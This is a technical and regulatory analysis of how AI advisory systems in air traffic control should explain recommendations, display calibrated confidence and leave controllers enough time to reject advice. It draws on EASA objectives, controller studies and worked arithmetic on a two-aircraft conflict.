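EXP-13 also has a weakness. EASA reasons that users who trust the system might accept a less detailed explanation, while those with low trust might want more information before accepting its decision. A developer who followed this reasoning would give the least information to Operator A, who accepts every recommendation and most needs a reason to stop doing so. It would be safer to base the level of detail on how reliable the recommendations are in the current conditions.

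EASA recommends explaining short-term, tactical matters before the system acts, and sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations. Operators then have to rely on what they learned in training about how the system works, which EASA calls "latent explainability". For example, a controller who already knows that the system ignores military traffic doesn't need a message about it during a conflict.

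EXP-17 is one sentence long, and EASA suggests no way of meeting it. This gap is serious because many explanations of machine learning come from a separate method that developers apply after training the model, and these explanations can be plausible without giving the real reason. For example, an explanation might attribute a right turn to aircraft B when the adviser proposes right turns in nearly every conflict, because most of its training examples were right turns. Theis and colleagues describe counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have to be different for the system to give a different result. Developers could use the same idea to test whether B was the reason. If they remove B from the recorded traffic and the adviser still proposes the turn, B was not the reason.

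### EASA's objectives on situation awareness

HF-01, HF-02 and HF-03 concern the operator's and the system's pictures of the traffic. EASA wrote them for Level 2B, where the system makes some decisions itself, so the heading adviser would not have to meet them, but they are still useful for its design.

HF-01 requires the system to build a "situation representation" of its surroundings, its own state and the user's state. EASA chose this term over "situation awareness" to avoid personifying AI, a concern the FAA shares. HF-02 requires the system to support the user's situation awareness with information that is relevant to the phase of operation or the user's task, or that the user has requested. The system doesn't have to show everything it has collected.

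HF-03 requires support for a shared picture of the situation, and EASA adds that users should be able to correct the system's picture. Suppose a controller has told aircraft B by radio to stop climbing, but the software still predicts a climb. The controller needs a quick way to enter the instruction, or the software will base its next recommendation on the wrong prediction.

EASA also says the shared picture should reflect the user's situation awareness. Following this literally would be dangerous if the controller had overlooked aircraft C. The system should accept corrections about instructions the controller has given, but keep showing an aircraft the controller has missed.

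### One recommendation in detail

Aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B is flying north at the same altitude. Both are flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. A is 25 miles and B is 22 miles from the point where their tracks cross. If neither turns, they will pass about 2 miles apart in just under three minutes, but controllers must keep them at least 5 miles apart. The adviser recommends turning A 15 degrees to the right.

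If A turns immediately, it will pass behind B at a distance of 6.4 miles (ignoring the few seconds it takes to turn). Each minute of delay reduces that distance by about 1.5 miles, so A has to turn within about 58 seconds to keep the required 5 miles.

| Information | Shown at once | Shown on request |
|---|---|---|
| Mode and task | "Advice only: radio the turn yourself" | The conditions in which the adviser withholds advice |
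| Data | Highlights on the aircraft that limit A's options, and a warning if any of their tracks is out of date | The source and age of each track, and the wind the system assumes |
| Reasons | "No turn: 2 miles. Right 15: 6.4 miles, behind B" | Why the system did not choose a left turn or a descent |
| Next action | "Turn within 58 seconds", counting down | When the system expects A to return to its route |

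The system should automatically display information that could expose an unsound recommendation, because controllers who already agree with a recommendation are unlikely to ask for more. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries. All eight said they would accept advice that matched their own assessment, and seven said they would not need an explanation in that case. If the controller and the adviser have both overlooked aircraft C, a "Why?" button is unlikely to help, because the controller will have little reason to press it. If the display highlights aircraft B but not C, the controller can at least see the omission.

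In this example, a left turn of the same size would be useless, because A and B would still pass only about 2 miles apart. A controller might reasonably ask why the system didn't recommend a left turn, but the answer doesn't help show whether the right turn is safe, so the system can leave it out until asked. Fennedy and colleagues call this kind of answer a contrastive explanation and consider it particularly important when the controller had another solution in mind.

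### Judging Hawk and Falcon by the aircraft they noticed

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) tried out highlights of this kind with controllers. The controllers thought aloud while watching two programs, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and decides on one instruction at a time. Falcon optimises the plans of all the relevant aircraft together and draws the plans on the screen.

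The display marked the "relevant" aircraft, meaning those that materially limited what a selected aircraft could safely and efficiently do. Hawk included any aircraft that might come too close to the selected one. Falcon also included aircraft that affected those, and so on.

The highlights helped controllers identify mistakes. In one case, they let controllers see why Hawk was too cautious. Hawk had marked a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the controllers noticed that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate, the gap shrinks by one mile every five minutes.

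The controllers could see the relevant aircraft but still did not understand every decision. They were baffled when Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. Falcon's plans gave them more information, but one controller found it "a lot to interpret", and overall they found Hawk easier to follow. Transparency did not always increase trust, and a good display should reduce trust when criticism of the program is fair. When one of the programs repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, a controller described "an increasing amount of negativity" towards it.

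These sessions are encouraging but preliminary evidence that relevant aircraft are worth showing. Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part, and the controllers were commenting on what the programs did, not accepting or rejecting recommendations. The sessions therefore show that the display can reveal a weakness to an expert who is looking for one, but not that a busy controller would notice it in time.

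### ARTIMATION: more explanation, less enthusiasm

In a controlled experiment for the European project ARTIMATION, Hurter, Degas and colleagues compared different amounts of explanation (*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*). They tested 11 experts and 10 students who were about to move from training to a control centre. Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers working in research or training.

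An algorithm proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft, and the participants saw them in three forms:

- The "black box" showed only the solution, with the instructions to give and the minimum distance between the aircraft.
- The "heat map" added green areas where an aircraft could safely go and red areas where it would meet a conflict.
- The "storyboard" showed the solution as a sequence of pictures, along with a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller delayed.

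For each conflict, the participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, had up to a minute to study the display, then drew the solution they wanted and answered questions. Each participant saw every form with three conflicts, the first as a warm-up.

All 11 experts preferred the black box. They found it clear, and it let them decide faster. Six of the 10 students also chose it for future use, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Across all participants, the black box scored significantly higher than the storyboard for understanding and significantly higher than both alternatives for acceptability. Trust ratings did not differ significantly among the three.

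In ARTIMATION, the display with the most explanation left people feeling that they understood less. This counts against the claim that more transparency improves understanding, which is among the guidelines that Cocchioni and colleagues drew from ARTIMATION and MAHALO. Familiarity may be part of the reason, as participants said the black box resembled the tools they already used and they had received only limited training on the new displays.

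The experiment also recorded brain activity that Hurter and colleagues interpret as a sign of acceptance. By this measure, the experts leaned towards the storyboard that they rejected in their answers. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the signal captures an instinctive reaction, free of habit. But the difference was not statistically significant, so it is a poor reason to overrule the 11 experts, who all gave the same answer.

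It is still unknown whether the explanations improved decisions. Hurter and colleagues report ratings, agreement and brain signals, but not how often participants rejected unsound solutions. The European Commission describes week-long tests of explanations in another project, TAPAS, and reports "impressive user acceptance". MAHALO did not include deliberately unsound advice either. These projects therefore provide moderate evidence about what controllers like, but almost none about whether explanations help them catch mistakes.

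There is less evidence from ships and railways. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies on transparency and related topics in autonomous and remotely operated vessels, published between 2015 and March 2025, and they regard this number as a sign of a major research gap. For rail, the link mentioned earlier between signallers' understanding of automatic route setting and how seldom they intervened does not show that a better explanation would change what they do.

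### When explanations are worth the time

Fennedy and colleagues asked their eight controllers to imagine a busy sector in which an AI system recommended turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. They then went through 11 reasons why a controller might want an explanation.

| Purpose | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
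| Learning from the system | 6 of 8 |
| Finding out why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the system | 4 of 8 |
| Confirming advice they already agreed with | 1 of 8, on request |

Demand for explanations was highest for reports and supervisors, but controllers ranked these two purposes as the least important of the 11 and ensuring safety as the most important. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with eight people. Much of the demand is therefore for explanations after the conflict is over, when there is time to read them.

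Two controllers liked the idea that the AI could write a report that protected them, which would defeat the purpose of EXP-17. EASA separately asks developers to record enough data to reconstruct what the system and the user did. Investigators should rely on that record rather than on a report written to defend someone.

Time matters more during live operations. ARTIMATION's participants had to look at each display for at least 30 seconds. In the example above, the distance between A and B would fall from 6.4 miles to 5.7 in that time. The participants also had only one conflict to deal with, while a working controller has a whole sector to manage. Some participants warned that the heat map could cover important information on the radar and that the storyboard could take up too much of a controller's attention.

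Cocchioni and colleagues therefore recommend giving explanations when there is time, and when the operator disagrees with the system or does not understand it. When time is short, they consider it enough to show the resulting distance between the aircraft. Leaving out the reasons is sensible then, but their recommendation also leaves out the highlights on relevant aircraft. The 6.4-mile figure covers only aircraft A and B, so it would look just as reassuring if the turn sent A towards C.

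Controllers' own requests support this. Controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues suggested a "Why?" button, short keyword messages, and text rather than sound, which people can mishear. One controller wanted explanations at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. By the time of the alert, a controller in the example would have almost no time to use one.

### Good explanations for bad advice

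An explanation can make unsound advice more convincing. Suppose a system recommends a dangerous turn because it has not accounted for aircraft C, but correctly reports that A will pass 6.4 miles behind B. That precise, true statement might discourage the controller from checking other traffic.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found this effect outside transport. People worked with an AI system on tasks such as classifying product reviews and answering law school entrance test questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept its answers, whether or not the answers were right. The effect may be weaker in a control room, because controllers have far more expertise in their work than those participants had in these tasks. But ARTIMATION's participants thought that controllers who had come to trust such tools might carry out suggestions without checking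 them.

EASA's guidance could make this worse, because it sometimes treats explanations as a way to win trust. One of its examples is an explanation that the system provides after acting, "in order to reinforce trust". Elsewhere it says that an explanation can rightly lower trust, for instance by warning of a malfunction. EXP-12 sets the better goal of helping the user judge whether the action is appropriate.

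Explanations that refer to something the operator can check are less likely to mislead. "Best of 5,000 solutions examined" gives the controller nothing to compare with the radar. For ships, Zhang and colleagues recommend displays that trace a proposed manoeuvre to the international collision regulations. Such a display might advise the officer of the watch to hold course because a crossing vessel on the port side has to give way, and show that the system has classified that vessel as an ordinary power-driven ship. Because the classification is shown, an officer who looks out of the window and sees the vessel fishing with nets out can tell that the advice is wrong and that their own ship must give way.

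A requirement should test explanations on bad advice as well as good:

> In a human-in-the-loop simulation with traffic as heavy as in service, controllers shall receive sound and unsound recommendations, both with and without explanations. The system itself shall generate the explanations for the unsound recommendations. With explanations, controllers shall reject more unsound recommendations or accept more sound ones than without them, and shall do no worse on either measure.

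The last sentence matters because evaluators who wrote the explanations themselves might make the bad ones too easy to spot. Requiring better results on one measure rules out explanations that only add reading.

### One recommendation, several options, or evidence for each

A system can give a single recommendation, rank several options, or show the evidence for and against each option without recommending any. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed the last approach in 2023 and called it evaluative AI. He argues that explaining a recommendation does not solve the problem described earlier, in which people check the machine's answer instead of looking for their own. With evaluative AI, people can also propose their own option and see the evidence for and against it.

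For aircraft A and B, an evaluative display might look like this:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Turn A right 15 degrees | 6.4 miles behind B | Takes A closer to C |
| Turn B right 15 degrees | 6.4 miles from A | B is about to leave the sector, so the next controller must agree |
| Descend A by 1,000 feet | Keeps A on its route | A burns more fuel at the lower altitude |

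A ranked list would also show the descent, but people may just take the top option. An operator who always did so would be no better than Operator A. Evaluators can test for this by sometimes ranking an unsound option first and a sound one second.

The evaluative display makes it hardest to approve an option without thinking, because it does not recommend one. But if each option takes 20 seconds to check, checking all three takes a minute, and the controller had only 58 seconds to turn A. The evidence can also be incomplete. If the system has missed C, the last column of the first row will be empty, and that option will look like the best choice.

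ARTIMATION's heat map was a partial test of this approach because it showed a range of safe paths alongside the proposed solution. Some students liked working out their own solution from it but pointed out that this took longer in complex conflicts. Participants valued the single solution most when a conflict was complex, particularly with more than two aircraft. This is a problem for evaluative AI in the control room, because controllers may least want to weigh options in the conflicts that have the most of them.

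EASA's objectives for Level 2B combine these approaches. Under HF-05, the system monitors what the user is doing in a complex situation. If its solution differs from the user's, it proposes one or more alternatives, describes their outcomes in terms such as time, workload and distance flown, and makes its reasons available. HF-08 also requires it to propose alternatives and support its positions.

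Cocchioni and colleagues recommend the opposite order, with the advice arriving before the operator has decided what to do. This saves the controller the work of finding a solution, whereas later advice lets the controller think independently first, so that a disagreement with the system is a useful warning. However, some of ARTIMATION's participants, mostly students, said that a solution different from their own made them doubt theirs, and one controller worried about falling behind the traffic after accepting a plan that was not his own.

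The time available should determine whether the system presents one recommendation or several options. When a conflict between aircraft is a minute away, a single recommendation with the relevant aircraft highlighted is most practical. A crew with an hour of fuel left can compare three diversion airports, and a dispatcher deciding which of two trains to hold can also compare options. Spending a few minutes reading is less risky for them, and the dispatcher may have information the software lacks, such as that a train's crew is about to run out of working hours.

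## How should the system show how confident it is?

A system should sort its recommendations into a few confidence levels, each based on a measured record of how often its recommendations were correct, and give a separate warning when conditions lie outside its operational design domain. Experiments have found little benefit from showing an exact percentage, even though it looks more informative. A percentage can also mislead a controller, who may think a recommendation marked "94%" is excellent although it falls below the 95.2% threshold calculated earlier.

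### Four meanings of "confidence"

| What the figure means | On the heading adviser's display | What the controller can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score from the model | "0.97" | Very little |
| Calibrated probability that the advice is sound | "99 in 100 like this are sound" | Decide how closely to check |
| Uncertainty about the forecast | "Passes 5.8 to 7.0 miles behind B" | See whether the worst case is still safe |
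| Warning about the operational design domain | "Outside tested conditions" | Solve the conflict without the adviser |

A raw score is the number a model assigns to each option. Developers often scale the scores to add to 1, which makes 0.97 look like a 97% chance of being right, though it may not be. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, notes that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated, so their high-confidence predictions are often wrong and their low-confidence ones can be right.

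Developers turn a raw score into a calibrated probability by comparing past scores with actual results. If 88% of the recommended turns that scored about 0.97 were sound, the display should show 88% for a turn with that score.

Forecast uncertainty concerns the traffic rather than the advice. In the earlier example, the turn is forecast to take aircraft A 6.4 miles behind aircraft B, but the wind could change that distance. A range of 5.8 to 7.0 miles stays above the required 5, while a range of 4.6 to 8.2 does not, although both centre on 6.4. A dispatcher deciding whether to hold a freight train faces the same problem when an express is forecast to be "12 minutes late, probably 6 to 25". If the freight train needs 15 minutes to get clear, the dispatcher may want to ring the next control centre before deciding.

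The system must have a separate warning for traffic unlike anything in the model's training data, because the model can still produce a high confidence score there. The score only compares the options with one another, so one turn can score much higher than the rest even when the model has no sound basis for judging any of them.

### How to measure calibration

A confidence figure is calibrated if 80% of the recommendations shown with 80% confidence are sound, 90% of those shown with 90%, and so on. A reliability diagram plots the displayed confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of recommendations that proved sound on the vertical axis. The points lie on the diagonal if the system is calibrated and below it if the system is overconfident.

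*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes two simulated assistants, one calibrated and one overconfident. The calibrated assistant displays a confidence between 50% and 95% and gives the right answer with exactly that probability. The overconfident one displays confidences from the same range but is right less often than they indicate. Its formula implies that it is right about 80% of the time when it displays 95%, and about 60% of the time when it displays 65%.

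The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators group the recommendations into bins by displayed confidence, find the gap between confidence and results in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*s* − *c*|

Here *n* is the number of recommendations in a bin, *N* is the total number of recommendations, *s* is the share of the bin's recommendations that were sound, and *c* is their average displayed confidence. The overconfident assistant has an ECE of about 7.5 percentage points.

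A confidence figure can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. If the heading adviser displayed "95%" beside all 1,000 recommendations, its ECE would be zero because 950 of them are sound, but the controller could not tell from the figure which 50 to reject. The overconfident assistant has a larger ECE but is more helpful, because its answers are better when it shows a higher figure. Its developer could correct the overconfidence by displaying 80% in place of 95%, but changing the number shown beside every recommendation would still not help the controller tell them apart.

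The choice of bins can also hide errors. Suppose an adviser is correct on 95% of 1,000 recommendations, and it labels 800 of them "99%" and the other 200 "79%" at random. With a single bin, the expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero, because the average confidence and the accuracy are both 95%. With a bin for each label, it would be about 6.4 percentage points. Developers should report the results at each confidence level as well as the average.

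### Two bands and what happens when one drifts

Now suppose the adviser's labels do reflect how likely a recommendation is to be sound. Of 800 recommendations labelled high confidence, 792 are sound (99%), and of 200 labelled low confidence, 158 are sound (79%). The high band is above the 95.2% threshold, so a controller can accept those recommendations after a routine check, or without one if time is very short. The low band is far below the threshold and needs closer scrutiny.

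An ordinary check is not quite enough for the low band. Operator B, who catches 80% of unsound advice and rejects 10% of sound advice, would accept about 142 sound recommendations and 8 unsound ones in this band. Then 94.4% of the accepted recommendations would be sound, just under the threshold. To reach it, B would have to catch 35 of the 42 unsound recommendations instead of about 34.

The table compares three ways of using the bands, with a wrong acceptance again 20 times as harmful as a wrong rejection (*r*). In the last column, the true rate in the high band has drifted down to 95%.

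| Policy | Checks per 1,000 | Loss per recommendation, high band 99% sound | Loss per recommendation, high band 95% sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept high, check low as B does | 200 | 0.344*r* | 0.984*r* |
| Accept high, reject low | 0 | 0.318*r* | 0.958*r* |
| Check everything as B does | 1,000 | 0.295*r* | 0.420*r* |

When the labels are accurate, the bands save B 800 checks but add a loss of 0.049*r* per recommendation. This is worthwhile if the time and attention spent on each check are worth more than about 0.061*r*.

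After the drift to 95%, the high band contains 40 unsound recommendations instead of 8 and falls just below the threshold, but the display still reads "high". The loss nearly triples for a controller who accepts that band unchecked, while it rises by less than half for one who checks everything. The ECE would rise from zero to only 3.2 points, which looks harmless. Controllers are unlikely to notice such a change, so the provider has to look for it in the system's records.

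A confidence band can also mix very different cases. In the earlier weather example, the low band could consist of all 100 thunderstorm recommendations, 60 of them sound, and 100 clear-weather recommendations, 98 of them sound. The band's 79% would then be accurate on average but too high for the thunderstorm group and too low for the clear-weather group. The clear-weather recommendations would be good enough to accept, and the label would add nothing useful to what a controller could learn by looking at the weather. Before paying for a confidence display, a provider should check that it works better than a simple rule such as going by the weather.

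### EASA's objectives on confidence and monitoring

EASA treats confidence as something the system should both display and monitor. Six objectives in Issue 2 of its concept paper relate to confidence.

| Objective | What the developer should do | Heading adviser |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Enable the system to indicate its level of confidence in an output | Marks each turn "high" or "low" |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain | Detects heavier traffic than in any test |
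| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | Detects a 90-degree turn when the limit is 30 |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays within the specified level | Detects a turn with too little confidence to display |
| EXP-18 | Cover the results of this monitoring in training and instructions | "If the warning appears, solve the conflict yourself" |
| EXP-19 | Inform the user of unsafe operating conditions in time to act | Warns before a storm reaches the sector |

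Under EASA's EXP-04, a confidence figure can come from "actual measurements" or from quantifying uncertainty, but the wording doesn't specify how closely the figure must match the system's results. An overconfident system's indication could therefore still comply. EASA also asks for the indication in explanations only "as needed", which leaves the developer to decide whether the controller sees it at all.

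EXP-05 covers both the range and the distribution of inputs. In a storm, a dozen aircraft may all leave their routes at once while each one's speed and altitude remain normal, so a range check finds nothing wrong. A monitor also needs some measure of how common that combination was in the training data.

Developers also need to define the domain precisely before they can monitor its boundary. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes processes and tools for doing this in line with EASA's guidance. Setting the boundary too tightly will produce nuisance warnings, with the consequences described earlier for conflict alerts, while setting it too loosely will let bad advice through.

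For the controller, EXP-18 and EXP-19 matter most. If a storm is 15 miles from the sector and moving at 30 knots, the controller has half an hour's notice, which is enough to plan for working without the adviser. A warning that arrives with a doubtful recommendation may leave less than a minute. Training must also cover how to respond to each message, because "low confidence" means check the advice more carefully and "outside tested conditions" means stop using it. Under a related objective, EXP-08, the system should record all monitoring results so that investigators can later establish whether a warning came in time.

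### The icing experiment

The best evidence that confidence indications can help comes from *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, in which McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested 30 instructor pilots with a neural network aid for detecting and handling ice on an aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

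The pilots who saw the aid's confidence updated had significantly fewer stalls due to icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. Reversing can be vital because ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane may call for opposite actions.

An earlier icing study, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared nine pilots who had no aid with nine who had a display of the aircraft's icing status and nine who had a display that told them what to do. Pilots with either display handled icing better than those with no aid when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than those with no aid, particularly if the display gave commands. A good confidence indication is therefore more useful on an aid that issues recommendations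 than on one that only describes the situation.

McGuirl and Sarter's result deserves considerable weight because they tested experienced professional pilots in a realistic task and counted stalls instead of collecting opinions. However, it is only one experiment on one hazard, with 15 pilots in each group.

One drawback was that many of the icing pilots reported disagreeing with all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*). Whether this is a bad rule depends on the stakes. In the two-band example, it would discard 158 sound recommendations to avoid 42 unsound ones, which at 20 to 1 is slightly better than B's ordinary check. With ice, either error could be about equally dangerous, so the 0.5 threshold for last-chance advice applies, and advice that is right 79% of the time is well worth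 taking.

A provider should set the boundary between confidence bands separately for routine and last-chance recommendations, because a "low confidence" label could otherwise discourage an operator from taking the best option available.

### Numbers, words, colours and ranges

Newer experiments have been less encouraging. Tatasciore and colleagues asked 131 students to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. An automated adviser recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, each recommendation was also labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students had learned in training that recommendations with these labels were right 90% and 60% of the time, respectively, and the labels were accurate.

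| | No confidence shown | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 73% | 74% | 64% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.3 s | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

The students used the confidence labels, but overall they did no better than students without them. The label "highly confident" made them quicker to agree, and they accepted more wrong advice. The labels changed how willing students were to accept advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Showing how the adviser had compared the vehicles did help them do this, mainly by helping them accept correct advice.

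Confidence labels need to be well calibrated, but calibration alone does not ensure that people catch wrong advice. These labels were extremely well calibrated, and people still found wrong advice hardest to catch when it was marked "highly confident."

Stating the system's confidence as a number has worked no better than stating it in words. Tatasciore and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged whether an image had more blue or more orange dots, with help from an automated aid. The aid gave its certainty as a numerical rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, and none of these improved how people used it. Alarms with three levels, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", have worked better than alarms with two. The tasks were different, so these results don't prove that three levels work better than a percentage, but they suggest that a level is most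 useful when it corresponds to something the operator can do.

The maritime evidence also comes from students. In the second experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants steered a simulated ship clear of another vessel with an aid that gave the right direction about 87% of the time. Half of them saw the aid's confidence beside each recommendation, but this brought no benefit. The confidence reflected how difficult the encounter was, which participants may partly have seen for themselves.

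Results from outside transport are mixed. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), users trusted the system less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide when it showed low confidence, while high confidence raised trust slightly. This response is appropriate if low-confidence advice is worse, but agreement doesn't show whether users rejected the right cases. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that displayed confidence helped people follow correct advice and resist incorrect advice. A 2020 experiment reviewed in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but were not enough to improve the decisions they made with the model. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched their answer, and the quality of the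 explanation made a substantial difference to its effect.

Wording can make people more careful. *The message matters*, a study of computer aids for detecting cancer, cites earlier work in which people searched images more thoroughly when they believed the aid was less accurate. But a provider that understated its system's reliability for this reason would also encourage controllers to reject sound advice. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites research suggesting that confidence values that don't match the true probabilities can encourage people to follow AI advice. A provider could therefore inflate the figures to raise acceptance rates.

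None of these results settles the choice of colours, so the argument for or against them rests mostly on existing practice. Cockpits reserve red for warnings and amber for cautions, and a crew could mistake an amber "low confidence" label for a problem with the aircraft. Green is riskier still, because a controller may read it as "safe" even though eight of the 800 recommendations in the high band are unsound. Plain words avoid both problems, provided that operators learn the figures behind them in training.

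A range is the natural way to show an uncertain forecast, because the operator can compare its worst end with a known limit. There is some support for displaying this kind of uncertainty. Tatasciore and colleagues note that messages such as "it is uncertain how fog will affect UV [uninhabited vehicle] speed", together with a full explanation, can help people accept correct advice more often. For ships, Zhang and colleagues propose chart displays of how close two vessels will pass and when. These displays show the risk of collision, and officers should not confuse that with the system's confidence, because a system can be almost certain that a collision is coming.

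### The operator's own confidence

Operators' confidence in their own judgment also strongly affects whether they follow advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own answer from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% of the time when it was highest. This analysis was exploratory, but the difference is large, and relying less on the AI when confident makes sense as long as confident people are more often right.

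Professionals may be too confident in their own judgment to benefit much from an aid. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared certified airport screeners with novices. The screeners were much more self-confident and detected more, but a diagnostic aid improved detection only for the novices. However, the difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of statistical significance, and the screeners may simply have had less room to improve.

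Asking operators to state their confidence seems to achieve little. In *Engaging with AI*, people who were asked to do this relied on the system much as before, perhaps because they struggled to relate their own confidence to the AI's accuracy. A controller with 58 seconds to act also has no time to fill in a rating scale.

A more useful question is how a controller's doubts should combine with the system's confidence. The table gives the chance that a recommendation is sound after B has checked it, assuming B's mistakes are unrelated to the system's.

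| | B's check finds a problem | B's check finds no problem |
|---|---|---|
| High band | 92.5% | 99.8% |
| Low band | 32% | 94.4% |

Only high-band advice that passes the check clears the 95.2% threshold. When B finds a problem with a high-band recommendation, B should reject it, even though about 12 out of 13 such rejections will be unnecessary. At these stakes, the one justified rejection prevents more harm than the 12 unnecessary ones cause, though a supervisor who didn't know the arithmetic might think B was too cautious.

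Operators should give a vague unease less weight than a specific problem. In the high band, they should let a doubt override the advice only if that doubt arises at least five times as often with unsound advice as with sound advice. B's check meets that standard because it raises a doubt eight times as often with unsound advice (80%) as with sound advice (10%). Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers learn a tool's weak spots over years, and this knowledge is likely to produce specific doubts like B's.

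The calculation fails if the controller and the system make the same mistakes. If both have overlooked aircraft C, a check that finds no problem adds no reassurance, and a "high confidence" label may stop the controller from looking again. The label should therefore appear beside the highlighted aircraft, which show the controller what the system took into account, and should never replace the highlighting.

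### A model requirement

A requirement has to cover both the accuracy of the labels and their effect on people. For the heading adviser, the part on accuracy could read:

Within the operational design domain, the system shall mark each recommendation as high or low confidence. The developer shall demonstrate, with 95% statistical certainty, that at least 98% of high-confidence recommendations are sound, using recommendations that were not used to build or adjust the system. Outside the domain, the system shall display a warning instead of a confidence level. Where a forecast allows, the warning shall appear at least ten minutes before conditions leave the domain.

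The adviser in the example would pass the 98% test because, with 8 unsound recommendations in 800, the true share of unsound advice is very probably below 1.8%. The margin above the 95.2% threshold allows for some drift before accepting high-band recommendations becomes a mistake.

The part on people could read:

In a human-in-the-loop simulation, controllers shall handle comparable traffic with and without the confidence levels. When the levels are shown, controllers shall reject more unsound recommendations or accept more sound ones, and do no worse at either. They shall also reject at least as large a share of the unsound recommendations marked "high" as they do when the same recommendations are unmarked.

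The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment would not have met this last condition. They rejected 64% of the wrong advice marked "highly confident", while students who saw no labels rejected 73%. The condition reduces the time that the bands could save, because controllers have to keep checking recommendations in the high band. A provider that wants to relax it should first show that it would detect a drop from 99% to 95% in the share of high-band recommendations that are sound before many of the extra unsound ones reached a controller.

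## Who has the final say, and how much time is needed to use it?

The right to refuse a recommendation is of little use unless the operator has enough time and information to judge it and a workable alternative. A controller who spots a fault in a recommended turn too late to arrange an alternative may have to radio the turn anyway, despite having full authority to refuse it. In its September conference paper, EASA accepts that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Regulators can answer that question for a given recommendation by adding up the time a refusal takes.

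### A time budget for one turn

In the earlier example, aircraft A must begin its 15-degree right turn within 58 seconds to stay 5 miles from aircraft B. A controller who rejects the turn could instead have A descend 1,000 feet, which takes 40 seconds at 1,500 feet a minute. If neither aircraft turns, they come within 5 miles of each other after 152 seconds, so A must start descending within 112 seconds.

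The times for the individual steps below are illustrative. A provider would measure them in a simulation.

| Step | What happens | Accept the turn | Reject it and descend A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The controller looks up from other traffic and sees the recommendation | 5 s | 5 s |
| Understanding | The controller reads it and finds both aircraft | 8 s | 8 s |
| Checking | The controller looks for other traffic near the new track | 20 s | 20 s |
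| Choosing | The controller decides and, after a rejection, finds and checks another solution | 3 s | 25 s |
| Acting | The controller radios the instruction, the pilot reads it back and the manoeuvre starts | 17 s | 17 s |
| Total | | 53 s | 75 s |
| Time available | | 58 s | 112 s |

Rejecting the recommendation takes 22 seconds longer than accepting it, so a time budget that covers only acceptance is too short. The controller has time to reject it here because the descent has a later deadline than the turn. If other traffic ruled out a descent, the controller might have to turn B, which has the same 58-second deadline as turning A. The controller would find the fault after 33 seconds and need 17 to act, leaving eight seconds to think of turning B, check it and get the next sector's agreement.

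The budget also shows a flaw in the display described earlier, which counts down the 58 seconds until A must turn. The controller has to start the radio call 17 seconds before the turn, so the countdown should last 41 seconds.

Interruptions can also delay the turn. If the controller first takes a 20-second call from another aircraft, A turns after 73 seconds and passes only 4.6 miles from B. The recommendation is no longer sound by the time the controller acts on it, so the system should have withdrawn or replaced it.

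The average response time is a poor basis for the time budget. If controllers take 53 seconds on average to accept a recommendation, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds, and the times follow a normal distribution, about 27% of acceptances will miss the 58-second deadline. For 95% to be on time, controllers would need about 66 seconds.

Controllers in Westin's experiment took five or six seconds on average to accept or reject a recommendation, far less than the 36 seconds in the table before an accepted turn is radioed. But all the advice in that experiment was workable, so their speed doesn't show that they could have caught a bad turn in the time allowed.

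When an operator has little time to accept or reject a recommendation, surprise can use up much of it. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports that a sudden event such as a lightning strike can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds.

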